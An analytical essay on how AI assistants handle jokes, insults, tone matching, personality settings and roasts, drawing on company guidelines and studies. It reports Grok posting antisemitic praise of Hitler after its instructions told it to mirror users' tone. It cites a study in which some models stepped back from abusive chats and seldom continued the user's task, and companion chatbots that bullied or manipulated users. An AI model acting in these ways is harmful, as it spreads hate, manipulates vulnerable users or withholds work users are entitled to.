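Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have, including warmth, directness and an ability to have fun. Anthropic leaves Claude to work out what such a character would do. Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

Anthropic compares Claude to an actor. Claude can change its voice or play a persona when a company or user asks, but its values and underlying personality should stay the same. Claude playing a rude pirate could therefore insult the user's code, but it should still give the right line number.

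Anthropic's honesty standard is stricter than OpenAI's in one respect. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can change, while Anthropic wants Claude basically never to tell lies, including white lies. Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may tell the user kindly about the problem on line 40, but it may not say that the code was fine.

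This would rule out most humour if it applied to every sentence, so Anthropic limits it to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude puts forward as true. Role-play that the user has set up, persuasive writing and arguing one side of a debate don't count as lies. The same reasoning covers banter. The distinction is harder to apply when a joke exaggerates something true, as the jokes about Lilo's wine did. If Claude jokes that a user's code is "held together with string", it doesn't mean the string literally, but the criticism of the code may be sincere.

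Users can ask Claude for crude language or blunt and harsh feedback. As with OpenAI's rule on profanity, it is unclear whether a user's swearing counts as asking the assistant to swear too. Anthropic does say that Claude should adapt its tone naturally to the setting, which suggests that a mild "hell of a bug" is acceptable but gives less guidance about anything stronger.

The two companies differ more clearly over rudeness that a business orders. OpenAI's 2025 rules let either a developer or a user lift the default against abuse, though the developer still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies. Anthropic tells Claude to refuse a company's instructions to demean users in ways they would not want. A comedy app could run on either model, since its customers come to be insulted. But if a phone company told its support assistant to mock people who forget their passwords, Claude should refuse,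 while OpenAI's abuse clause alone would not prevent its model from complying.

Anthropic also doesn't want Claude to be servile. The constitution says Claude should value being helpful without depending on users' approval, and may set boundaries when people insult or abuse it. Claude can also end some abusive chats. An assistant with that disposition wouldn't need to retaliate against insults or apologise for a crash it didn't cause.

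### What happened when Grok copied the tone

Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people in public on the social network X. In July 2025 it posted praise of Adolf Hitler and antisemitic remarks, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised on 12 July and blamed a change to the code that supplied Grok's instructions on X, which had been active for about 16 hours. It said the underlying language model was not the cause.

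xAI said it had traced the behaviour to a few lines by testing the instructions with parts removed. One line told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response. A third asked it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put matching the earlier posts in a thread ahead of its other values, even when those posts were hateful. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new instructions.

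The instruction about tone resembles what OpenAI wanted from a model that receives "yooooooooo", but an assistant that copies a user's tone may also copy the user's opinions. A cheerful greeting contains no opinions, so the assistant can safely match it. In a hateful post, much of the tone comes from contempt for a group of people, and a reply that fully reflects it will express the same contempt. OpenAI's example of the grounded teenager shows the same problem on a small scale, since the rejected reply used the teenager's slang and also took the teenager's side in the argument.

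Grok's instructions on X asked it both to match the tone of others and to be bold, and in practice the model's other values did not limit how it followed them. OpenAI designed its order of authority to prevent this. A hint can change how casual the assistant sounds, but it can't lift the ban on hateful content.

The episode is weaker evidence about tone matching alone, because the three lines were active together and the one about giving offence may have caused much of the harm. The account also comes from the company responsible, which had an interest in blaming a few lines of instructions rather than its model. Still, the episode suggests that developers who tell an assistant to match a user's tone also need to tell it what it must not copy.

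Posting in public made Grok's problems worse. A user who teases an assistant in private is the only person who sees its reply, and can object at once. On X, Grok replied in threads where several strangers might be arguing, so it could please one person by attacking another. OpenAI's rule about the slow-typing coworker protects people who are attacked this way, because a user who is enjoying an insult is unlikely to defend its target.

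### Choosing a manner from a menu

Some companies let users choose a tone directly. In August 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. It renamed some that November and added others, including Professional, Candid and Quirky. In December it added separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji.

The 2025 Spec includes a commitment that customization in ChatGPT should never override any principle above the guideline level, and Mowshowitz found the section containing it unchanged in the new edition. So a cynical ChatGPT may sound world-weary, but it should be as truthful as a friendly one. It is less clear whether someone who selects a cynical personality has explicitly asked for insults. The name suggests sarcasm about the world in general, which a user might enjoy without wanting any of it aimed at them.

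Unlike a single personality, a separate warmth control lets users reduce friendliness without also asking for hostility. However, Ibrahim and colleagues' results with cold models give little reason to expect that doing so would also make answers more accurate.

In October 2025 Microsoft introduced a style for its Copilot assistant called Real Talk, which it presented as challenging users' assumptions while adapting to their manner. Someone might want an assistant to disagree more but not to talk like them, and a user who gets both in a single setting can't easily tell which helped. The experiments on warmth and agreement give a reason to offer these choices separately.

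xAI has offered rougher characters. In February 2025 it gave Grok's voice feature an "unhinged" mode that swore at people and insulted them. The name gives more warning than "Cynic" does, and it meets part of Cai and colleagues' condition that users should know what they are choosing. It says less about limits. A user who turns the mode on for fun has not said which subjects are too painful to joke about, and may not know until the assistant reaches one.

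A personality setting also reflects only what the user wanted when they chose it. Someone in a good mood might choose a sarcastic personality. Weeks later, after missing a deadline, they may type "I'm such an idiot", and an assistant that still follows the setting could agree.

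## How far should an assistant join in?

A personality setting can't adjust to a user's mood, so an assistant has to judge from each message how far to go along with a joke or an insult. It could stay courteous whatever the user does, match the user's manner, or challenge the user, even harshly, once they have agreed to it.

### The case for each position

A courteous reply is safe even when the assistant has misread what the user meant. This matters because an assistant talks to huge numbers of strangers, can't see their faces, and rarely finds out when a joke has hurt someone. *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024) bases courtesy on respect and lists three duties AI systems owe their users: to affirm their autonomy, competence and self-worth. Users who swear still deserve this respect. There is some evidence that people dislike seeing rudeness returned,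 even to a machine. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude to a rude robot, mainly because it might affect bystanders or the rude person themselves. Twelve also found such rudeness understandable to some extent.

One argument for matching a user's tone is that someone who makes a joke and gets a stock reply feels rebuffed. Uniform politeness also has a cultural bias. Cai and colleagues argue that the manners of commercial assistants reflect Euro-American norms. They cite the educator Lisa Delpit, who argued that people outside a "culture of power" have to learn its indirect ways of speaking. A user whose friends show trust by mocking each other may find a polite assistant cold, and may reasonably ask why the company's manners should prevail over their own.

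Supporters of harsh challenge can point out that people pay coaches and editors to be hard on them. Cai and colleagues add that training on raters' immediate reactions may favour comfortable answers over useful ones. They want users to consent to the harshness and be able to adjust it, and designers to try the system on themselves first. In one of their prototypes, the "Yes & Game", the system insults players, who have to agree creatively with each insult. Cai and colleagues think this could help only people who are ready for the discomfort.

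These positions conflict less than they seem to. Courtesy is the best default with a stranger, matching a user's tone makes sense once they have shown how they like to talk, and the assistant should be harsh only when asked. The hard part is judging what a particular user has shown or asked for.

### A rule for uncertain cases

As an illustration, let p be the chance that the user is playing, b the benefit of joining in if they are, and c the harm of joining in if they are not. If a plain, friendly reply counts as zero, the expected gain from joining in is:

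pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive when:

p > c/(b + c)

If a misjudged joke in a casual chat does twice as much harm as a good one does good, b is 1 and c is 2, so the assistant should join in when p is above 2/3 (about 0.67). Suppose 800 of the 1,000 users who typed "you useless toaster" are joking, and the assistant reads each group correctly 85 per cent of the time. It will read 710 messages as jokes, of which 680 are, so p is 0.96 and it should join in. If a fault has destroyed people's work and only 200 of the 1,000 are joking, it will read 290 messages as jokes, of which only 170 are. That makes p 0.59, so it should answer plainly even though the message looks like a joke.

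With a user who may be distressed, the harm is much greater. If c is 30 and b is still 1, p must exceed 30/31, or about 0.97. Even the assistant that was right about 96 per cent of apparent jokes should hold back.

An explicit invitation raises p, the probability that the user is playing. Suppose p is 0.5 and the user types "Roast me". If playful users are 20 times as likely as others to type this, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, and p rises to 0.95. But someone at a low point might type "Go on, roast me, I deserve it". If playful users are only twice as likely as others to send that message, p rises to 0.67, far below the 0.97 needed.

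The assistant can also change b and c by choosing a milder joke. If it makes a quick joke about itself and then gives the answer the user needs, b might be 0.5 and c 0.25, so p only has to exceed a third. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a laugh for one user doesn't really compensate another for being hurt. The rule still helps explain why the same message can deserve a joke in one conversation and a plain answer in another.

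### One insult in three settings

Suppose a user calls an assistant "you glorified autocomplete" in three conversations. In the first, the user and the assistant have spent ten minutes inventing names for a bakery. In the second, the assistant has just suggested a fix that didn't work, for the fourth time. In the third, the user has lost their job, has hardly slept for a week and has written that they can't see the point of anything.

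| Setting | Deferential reply | Matching reply | Measured reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-joke | "I'm sorry that one fell short. I'm only a language model, but I'll try to do better." | "Says the human who needed autocomplete to name a bakery." | "Autocomplete suggests 'Bread Pitt'. Autocomplete is not sorry." |
| After four failed fixes | "I'm so sorry. I completely understand your frustration. Let me try again." | "This autocomplete didn't write the mess it's trying to fix." | "That's four misses. They all assumed the file was loading, and I never checked. Run this line and tell me what it prints." |
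| After disclosing distress | "I'm so sorry. I understand that you're frustrated, and I apologise if I upset you." | "And yet here you are, confiding in one." | "I am a program, and you deserve a person to talk to as well. You said you can't see the point of anything. Are you having thoughts of suicide? If you might act on them, please call emergency services or a crisis line now." |

In the bakery conversation, the deferential reply treats a joke as a complaint and ends the game. The matching reply would probably go down well, since few people are sensitive about needing help with a pun. The measured reply is slightly safer because it keeps the assistant as the butt of the joke, and it supplies the next pun. Clausen and colleagues found that self-mockery made a voice assistant seem less intelligent, but that assistant had just misheard a request, whereas this one has just done what the user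 wanted.

After four failed fixes, the user needs a reason to believe that the fifth will be different. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that chatbots can't truly apologise, because an apology requires a moral agent who can intentionally change its behaviour. It adds that a rote apology for a significant harm may even be insulting. Four bad fixes are a small harm, so a brief "sorry" would do no damage, but "let me try again" doesn't give the user a reason to expect a better result. The matching reply blames the user for the assistant's mistakes, whereas the measured reply admits the failure, names the assumption behind it and changes the method.

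In the third conversation, the user may be insulting the assistant partly out of embarrassment at having confided in a machine. The matching reply makes that embarrassment worse. The deferential reply responds to the insult and ignores what the user disclosed. The measured reply accepts the part of the insult that is true, then asks directly about the most worrying thing the user wrote, because "can't see the point" could mean several things.

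An example in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) shows how stock sympathy can fail. A man complains that his girlfriend looks at other men. He dismisses counselling and calls the chatbot "useless". The chatbot begins three of its replies with "I understand", while he keeps telling it that it doesn't. It advises him against taking matters into his own hands, but in the exchange shown it never asks what he intends to do or whether his girlfriend is safe.

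### The same judgement in every tone

An assistant's facts and judgements should stay the same whatever tone it uses. If a program's fault is in line 40, the assistant should say so whether it writes formally, casually ("yeah, it's line 40") or like a pirate ("Line 40 be the scurvy culprit"). A poem that deserves four out of ten should get four in any tone. Developers can test this by asking for the same review in several tones, removing the jokes and slang, and checking that the same claims remain.

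Models don't always meet this standard. In *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), people asked GPT-4o whether a toy company should warn customers about a dangerous product if doing so could destroy the company and 200 jobs. GPT-4o's emphasis on the public interest averaged 3.36 with neutral users and 2.65 with users who expressed anger. The evidence is weak, because the overall difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance and the paper's abstract and results disagree about which emotions had which effects. But any real shift would be a fault, because the danger to the public didn't depend on how the user felt.

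When a joke exaggerates a sincere criticism, the assistant can follow it with the literal assessment: "This code is held together with string. It runs, but two functions will break if the file is empty."

Bluntness should be about the work, not the person. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a distinction by the philosopher Stephen Darwall that helps explain why. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, while appraisal respect is esteem that people earn, often by excelling at something. A reviewer can have a low opinion of a user's code without treating the user as any less of a person. "This function does three jobs and should be split" is useful, but "You clearly can't write functions" insults the user without explaining how to fix the code.

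Criticism of the work is harder to separate from criticism of the person when the work is a memoir, or when the problem is the user's own behaviour. Someone who has rewritten an email six times without sending it may need to be told. The assistant can describe what they did ("This is the sixth draft, and the second was ready to send") without calling them a coward.

### Slang first, teasing by invitation

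If a user writes casually, the assistant can shorten its sentences and use some slang. If the user swears about a bug, it can agree that it's a hell of a bug. The assistant needs stronger evidence that the user wants it for each step from informality towards insult, because a misjudged insult can spoil the conversation, while an unwelcome "yeah" does almost no harm.

A user who types "you useless toaster" has invited jokes about toasters, so an assistant helping to debug code can reply, "The toaster suspects line 40." A joke about the user's programming needs permission, which can be an explicit request or a game in which the user has already made themselves the target.

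When an assistant teases a user, the safest subjects are trivial or obviously untrue. It might accuse someone of smuggling semicolons across the border, or point out that their folder contains "final", "final2" and "final_REALLY". "You never finish anything" could be just as funny, but it may hurt a user who has long suspected it's true. People enjoy friendly insults that are partly true, so this norm will rule out some good jokes. But an assistant that has just met a user can't tell which true remarks are safe, and it can make plenty of jokes that are obviously untrue.

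Friends tease each other without asking permission, and Cai and colleagues see a "latent paternalism" in assistants that assume what suits some users suits everyone. But a default is only mildly paternalistic if the user can change it with one sentence. Refusing a clear request for a roast would be much more paternalistic, because the assistant would be overriding an adult's choice of entertainment.

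A request for more teasing is harder to follow when the user seems hurt. In an experiment by Cox and colleagues, one participant expected to be too upset to eat after a fairly mild reply. The assistant should stop at the first sign of hurt, such as an "ouch", a serious answer to a joke or a sudden change from long messages to short ones. If the user asks it to continue, it can check once ("Happy to, but did that last one sting?") and then accept a clear yes, unless something suggests the user is in danger.

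If the assistant stops joking because the user seems hurt, it should do so briefly. It can write "Fair enough, back to the loop" and return to the program. A long apology draws attention to the hurt and may oblige the user to reply that it's fine. If the user wasn't hurt, the assistant has only dropped one joke, which the user can easily bring back.

### When the insults keep coming

An assistant that doesn't retaliate still has several options. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, compared eight models in scripted conversations about harmless tasks such as coding and planning. Over five messages, the user went from a neutral request through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Three other models then classified each reply, and people checked a sample. These are the results for five of the models after the final message, from 48 conversations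 each:

| Model | Ended the conversation for good | Stepped back but could resume | Did some work on the task | Objected to the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.2% | 22.9% | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 87.5% | 14.6% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 6.2% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.0% | 29.2% | 91.7% | 75.0% |

Claude Fable 5 offered further help in all 48 of its final replies but worked on the task in only seven. A reply such as "I can help when you're ready" is polite but doesn't fix a crashing program. Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.5 objected to the abuse in three-quarters of their replies and usually kept working. An assistant can therefore set a boundary while still helping, for example by saying, "I'll keep working on this, but drop the insults. The file is empty, which is why line 12 fails."

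Guey and colleagues didn't record jokes, apologies or moral condemnation, so their results don't show whether any model insulted the user back. The judging models saw only the last message and the reply, and a message full of abuse may have given the assistant little to do. The tested models date from July 2026, and developers have released newer ones since. Still, the tested models differed greatly, which suggests that developers should check whether an assistant keeps helping as well as whether it stays polite.

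When a user with a legitimate task keeps insulting the assistant, the best response seems to be to object once, briefly, and keep working. Ending the chat makes more sense when there is no task left and the user is being cruel for the sake of it. The assistant shouldn't expect its patience to reform users. In *Taming Toxic Talk*, an experiment with 893 Reddit users, calm conversations with chatbots produced no significant change in their toxic behaviour over the following month.

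One objection to all this patience is that it makes abuse seem normal. Bernays and colleagues found some evidence for this. They told some participants to blame ChatGPT for its answers and say it should feel ashamed, and told others to praise it. All of them then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product. Hostility in the emails averaged 2.08 after blame and 1.21 after praise. But they report no significant difference between blame and a neutral tone, so the gap may come from praise making people kinder. The participants were also following instructions and wrote their emails soon afterwards, so the experiment doesn't show whether habitually insulting assistants has lasting effects.

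Earlier research on voice assistants found no sign that the way young adults treated them affected how they treated people, according to BYU Marriott, Brigham Young University's business school. The researchers, Nathan Burton and a colleague named Gaskin, had expected an effect. They thought they found none because adults didn't see those assistants as humanlike enough. Current assistants converse far more like people, so the finding may no longer hold.

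People may also repeat the assistant's language to each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that people were 16 per cent more likely to use words an AI had used when they later talked to each other without it. The study wasn't about insults, but it is another reason for an assistant not to offer them unasked. Neither result justifies lecturing a user for calling the assistant a "useless toaster" once. An assistant that objects to every insult would irritate people who were joking, and users would probably take an objection more seriously if it were rare.

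### Children, groups and absent people

Children may be more likely than adults to carry habits from machines to people. *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, by Hiniker, Wang and colleagues, reports a study of 22 children aged five to ten. A talking agent taught them to say "bungo" to make it speak faster. As GeekWire reports, 68 per cent of the children used the word when a parent deliberately spoke slowly, but only 18 per cent used it with a researcher. About half kept using it at home over the next day, often as a joke. Reassuringly, the children seem to have known whom they could play with, but a child who learns an insult from an assistant may well try it on a parent or sibling.

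An assistant often doesn't know a user's age, so if a message mentions homework or a teacher, the assistant should avoid personal insults even when the user asks for them. It can offer word games or jokes about itself instead. Teenagers tease each other constantly and may find this tame, but they lose little, and a teenager who takes an insult badly may be less able than an adult to dismiss it or tell anyone.

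Jokes about groups need care because they affect people who never agreed to them. Making the joke obviously untrue doesn't help much, since some readers believe the stereotype. If a wheelchair user asks for jokes about the wheelchair, the assistant can make fun of their reckless cornering without making disability the punchline.

Someone outside the conversation can't object, correct the story or ask the assistant to stop. If a user complains about a sister who is always late, the assistant can joke about lateness or cold dinners. It shouldn't join in calling her selfish, because it has heard only one side. If the user might hurt the person they're angry with, as with the man who complained about his girlfriend, matching their tone could encourage them to do it.

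### Roasts from memory

PetaPixel's *People are Using ChatGPT to Roast Their Instagram Profiles* (2024) describes people giving ChatGPT screenshots of their profiles and asking it to be as mean as possible. Those profiles contain what people have chosen to show others. By 2026 it had become fashionable to ask for a roast based on past conversations with the assistant, which may include things the user has told nobody else. Kumar (2026), in *ChatGPT Roast Trend*, reports that these roasts joked about people's careers, habits and relationships, and that users posted screenshots of them.

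TechRadar's *I tried letting ChatGPT roast me* shows why roasts are popular. ChatGPT told the writer, Eric Hal Schwartz, "You don't have hobbies. You have temporary obsessions". When asked for something harsher, it joked that organising systems had become Schwartz's real hobby. An assistant may have months of a user's plans and complaints to draw on, far more material than a comedian can get from a few minutes with a stranger. Schwartz enjoyed the jokes and went back to an abandoned bookbinding project, which is slight evidence that insults can motivate people.

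Schwartz also suspected that one joke reflected the many ChatGPT features a technology writer has to test. An assistant can base a roast only on what the user has brought to it. If someone uses it mainly when they are stuck, their chats will make them look always stuck, and a roast based on those chats may feel like an accurate verdict on their whole life.

In the Tom's Guide article *I used ChatGPT's viral roast prompt*, Amanda Caswell asked ChatGPT for a "brutally honest" roast about what most often held her back. The result seemed uncomfortably accurate, but she noticed that it mostly repeated her own self-doubt. She then asked ChatGPT to label each criticism as a fact, an assumption or a cognitive distortion, and to give evidence for and against it. Many of the statements that had felt true turned out to be assumptions. For example, it was a fact that a project had done worse than expected,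 but an assumption that everyone else was doing better.

Caswell found the exercise valuable, mainly because of the follow-up. If someone stopped after the roast, a system that seemed to know them would have confirmed their worst suspicions about themselves. ChatGPT's labels aren't independent evidence, since the same model made the criticisms and had only the information Caswell had given it. Her prompt also asked for a roast and an honest assessment at once, making it hard to tell the exaggerations from the sincere judgements. An assistant could write the jokes first and then offer a separate assessment in plain language.

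The main danger in a roast is that its subject can hurt even a user who sincerely wants one. The decision rule misses this because it treats a playful user as safe to joke with. Memory makes such hurt more likely if the assistant searches it for the most painful material, but knowing about a user's divorce or debts can also help the assistant avoid those subjects. Unless the user names such a subject, the assistant should use these memories only to avoid it, and should joke about harmless habits such as collecting productivity apps.

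Few people remember everything they have typed over several months, so a user who asks for a roast based on "everything you know about me" can't know whether they are agreeing to jokes about the divorce. Someone who described their debts to get help with a budget wasn't offering them as material for jokes. The assistant can ask a short question, such as "Just your habits, or is work fair game too?" If the user replies that the divorce is fair game, the assistant can joke about it, preferably about the paperwork and not the former spouse, who may end up reading the roast if the user posts it.

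### Is a patient assistant servile?

An assistant that puts up with insults and never returns them may seem servile. In *I've told AI countless times to quit that servile tone*, the newspaper columnist Eastwood (2026) complains that AI responds by "snivelling". Eastwood's complaint is about how the assistant sounds, whereas philosophers have asked whether it would be wrong to create a willing servant at all.

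Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* that it would be wrong to build Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara has humanlike intelligence and emotions, and wants above all to serve the girl she belongs to. She is happy, but Schwitzgebel objects that her makers left her unable to value herself as anyone's equal. He and Mara Garza had earlier proposed the Self-Respect Design Policy, under which any AI that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should have an appropriate sense of its own worth.

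One of his arguments starts from the common belief that it is good to recognise the worth of other people. It would be strange if it were good to recognise everyone's worth except your own. If you saw a train full of passengers in a mirror and then realised that one of them was you, you wouldn't conclude that this passenger alone deserved no respect.

Steve Petersen has defended the creation of AI servants. He argues that if a person can reasonably choose to wash dishes for a living, someone could design an AI that reasonably and gladly makes the same choice. Schwitzgebel replies that a self-respecting dishwasher takes the job because it serves their own interests, and can leave when it stops doing so. Klara's interests always come second. Other philosophers object to designed servitude for different reasons. Walker considers it slavery, Chomanski thinks it shows the vice of manipulativeness,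 and Bales argues that it violates the servant's autonomy.

All of this concerns AI systems that are persons, meaning that they have moral standing similar to a human's. Schwitzgebel thinks we won't know how to identify such systems within twenty years, and calls even a century optimistic. He fears that people will create equals and treat them as servants. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, worry instead that people already treat current chatbots as equals when they are only tools. They argue that chatbots imitate human language but lack the capacities needed for genuine mutual respect, so people who treat them as moral agents may fail to respect themselves. Both worries could be justified, because they concern different systems.

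Neither argument gives an assistant a reason to insult people back. Klara's problem is what she wants, and better comebacks wouldn't fix it. Cai and colleagues mention home robots that hobbyists have modelled on GLaDOS, a sarcastic video game computer. These robots express contempt for their owners but still obey them, so an assistant can be rude and completely subordinate. A person can also be patient with an angry customer without losing self-respect.

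Eastwood's complaint does support a change of manner. Grovelling wastes the user's time and often means apologising for things the assistant didn't do, so an assistant can stop grovelling without claiming any dignity for itself. If a user wrongly blames it for a crash, it can reply, "No, that crash came from line 40," which is neither servile nor rude.

### Friendship, attention and long chats

Banter between friends works partly because it shows that the friendship can survive an insult. An assistant that banters well may therefore suggest a closeness that doesn't exist, and a company that earns more when people stay longer has a reason to encourage that impression. Some people already have intense relationships with chatbots. A companion that goes along with nearly everything may keep users talking, but it isn't looking after them. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) examined conversations with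 companion chatbots, some of which had turned into bullying, verbal abuse or emotional manipulation. The chatbots refused fewer than 10 per cent of users' harmful messages and deflected fewer than 10 per cent, although they politely refused about 12 per cent when self-harm was involved.

The most suspect jokes are those that make it harder for the user to leave. If a user types "Right, I'm off to bed", the assistant might answer "Quitting already, coward?" This could be affectionate between friends, but from a product it is pressure to keep using it. "Night. The semicolons will keep" is just as playful without the pressure. An assistant can also let the user start each round of teasing, and avoid claiming that it missed them or treats them differently from everyone else. Some users would enjoy this pretence, and they can ask for a character who says such things, knowing that it is a character.

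Banter can also become much harsher over a long chat without anyone choosing it. If each insult is 10 per cent sharper than the last, the eleventh will be about 2.6 times as sharp as the first. Each reply looks reasonable next to the message before it, so the user may not notice the change until a joke hurts. The assistant should therefore compare a new joke with what the user originally asked for as well as with the latest message.

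If the user has clearly made the banter harsher themselves, the assistant can follow, but more slowly, staying a little milder than they are. It should also stop bantering when the user changes the subject. A user who moves from trading insults to asking about a lump on their neck should get a plain answer, even if the question ends with "you glorified autocomplete".
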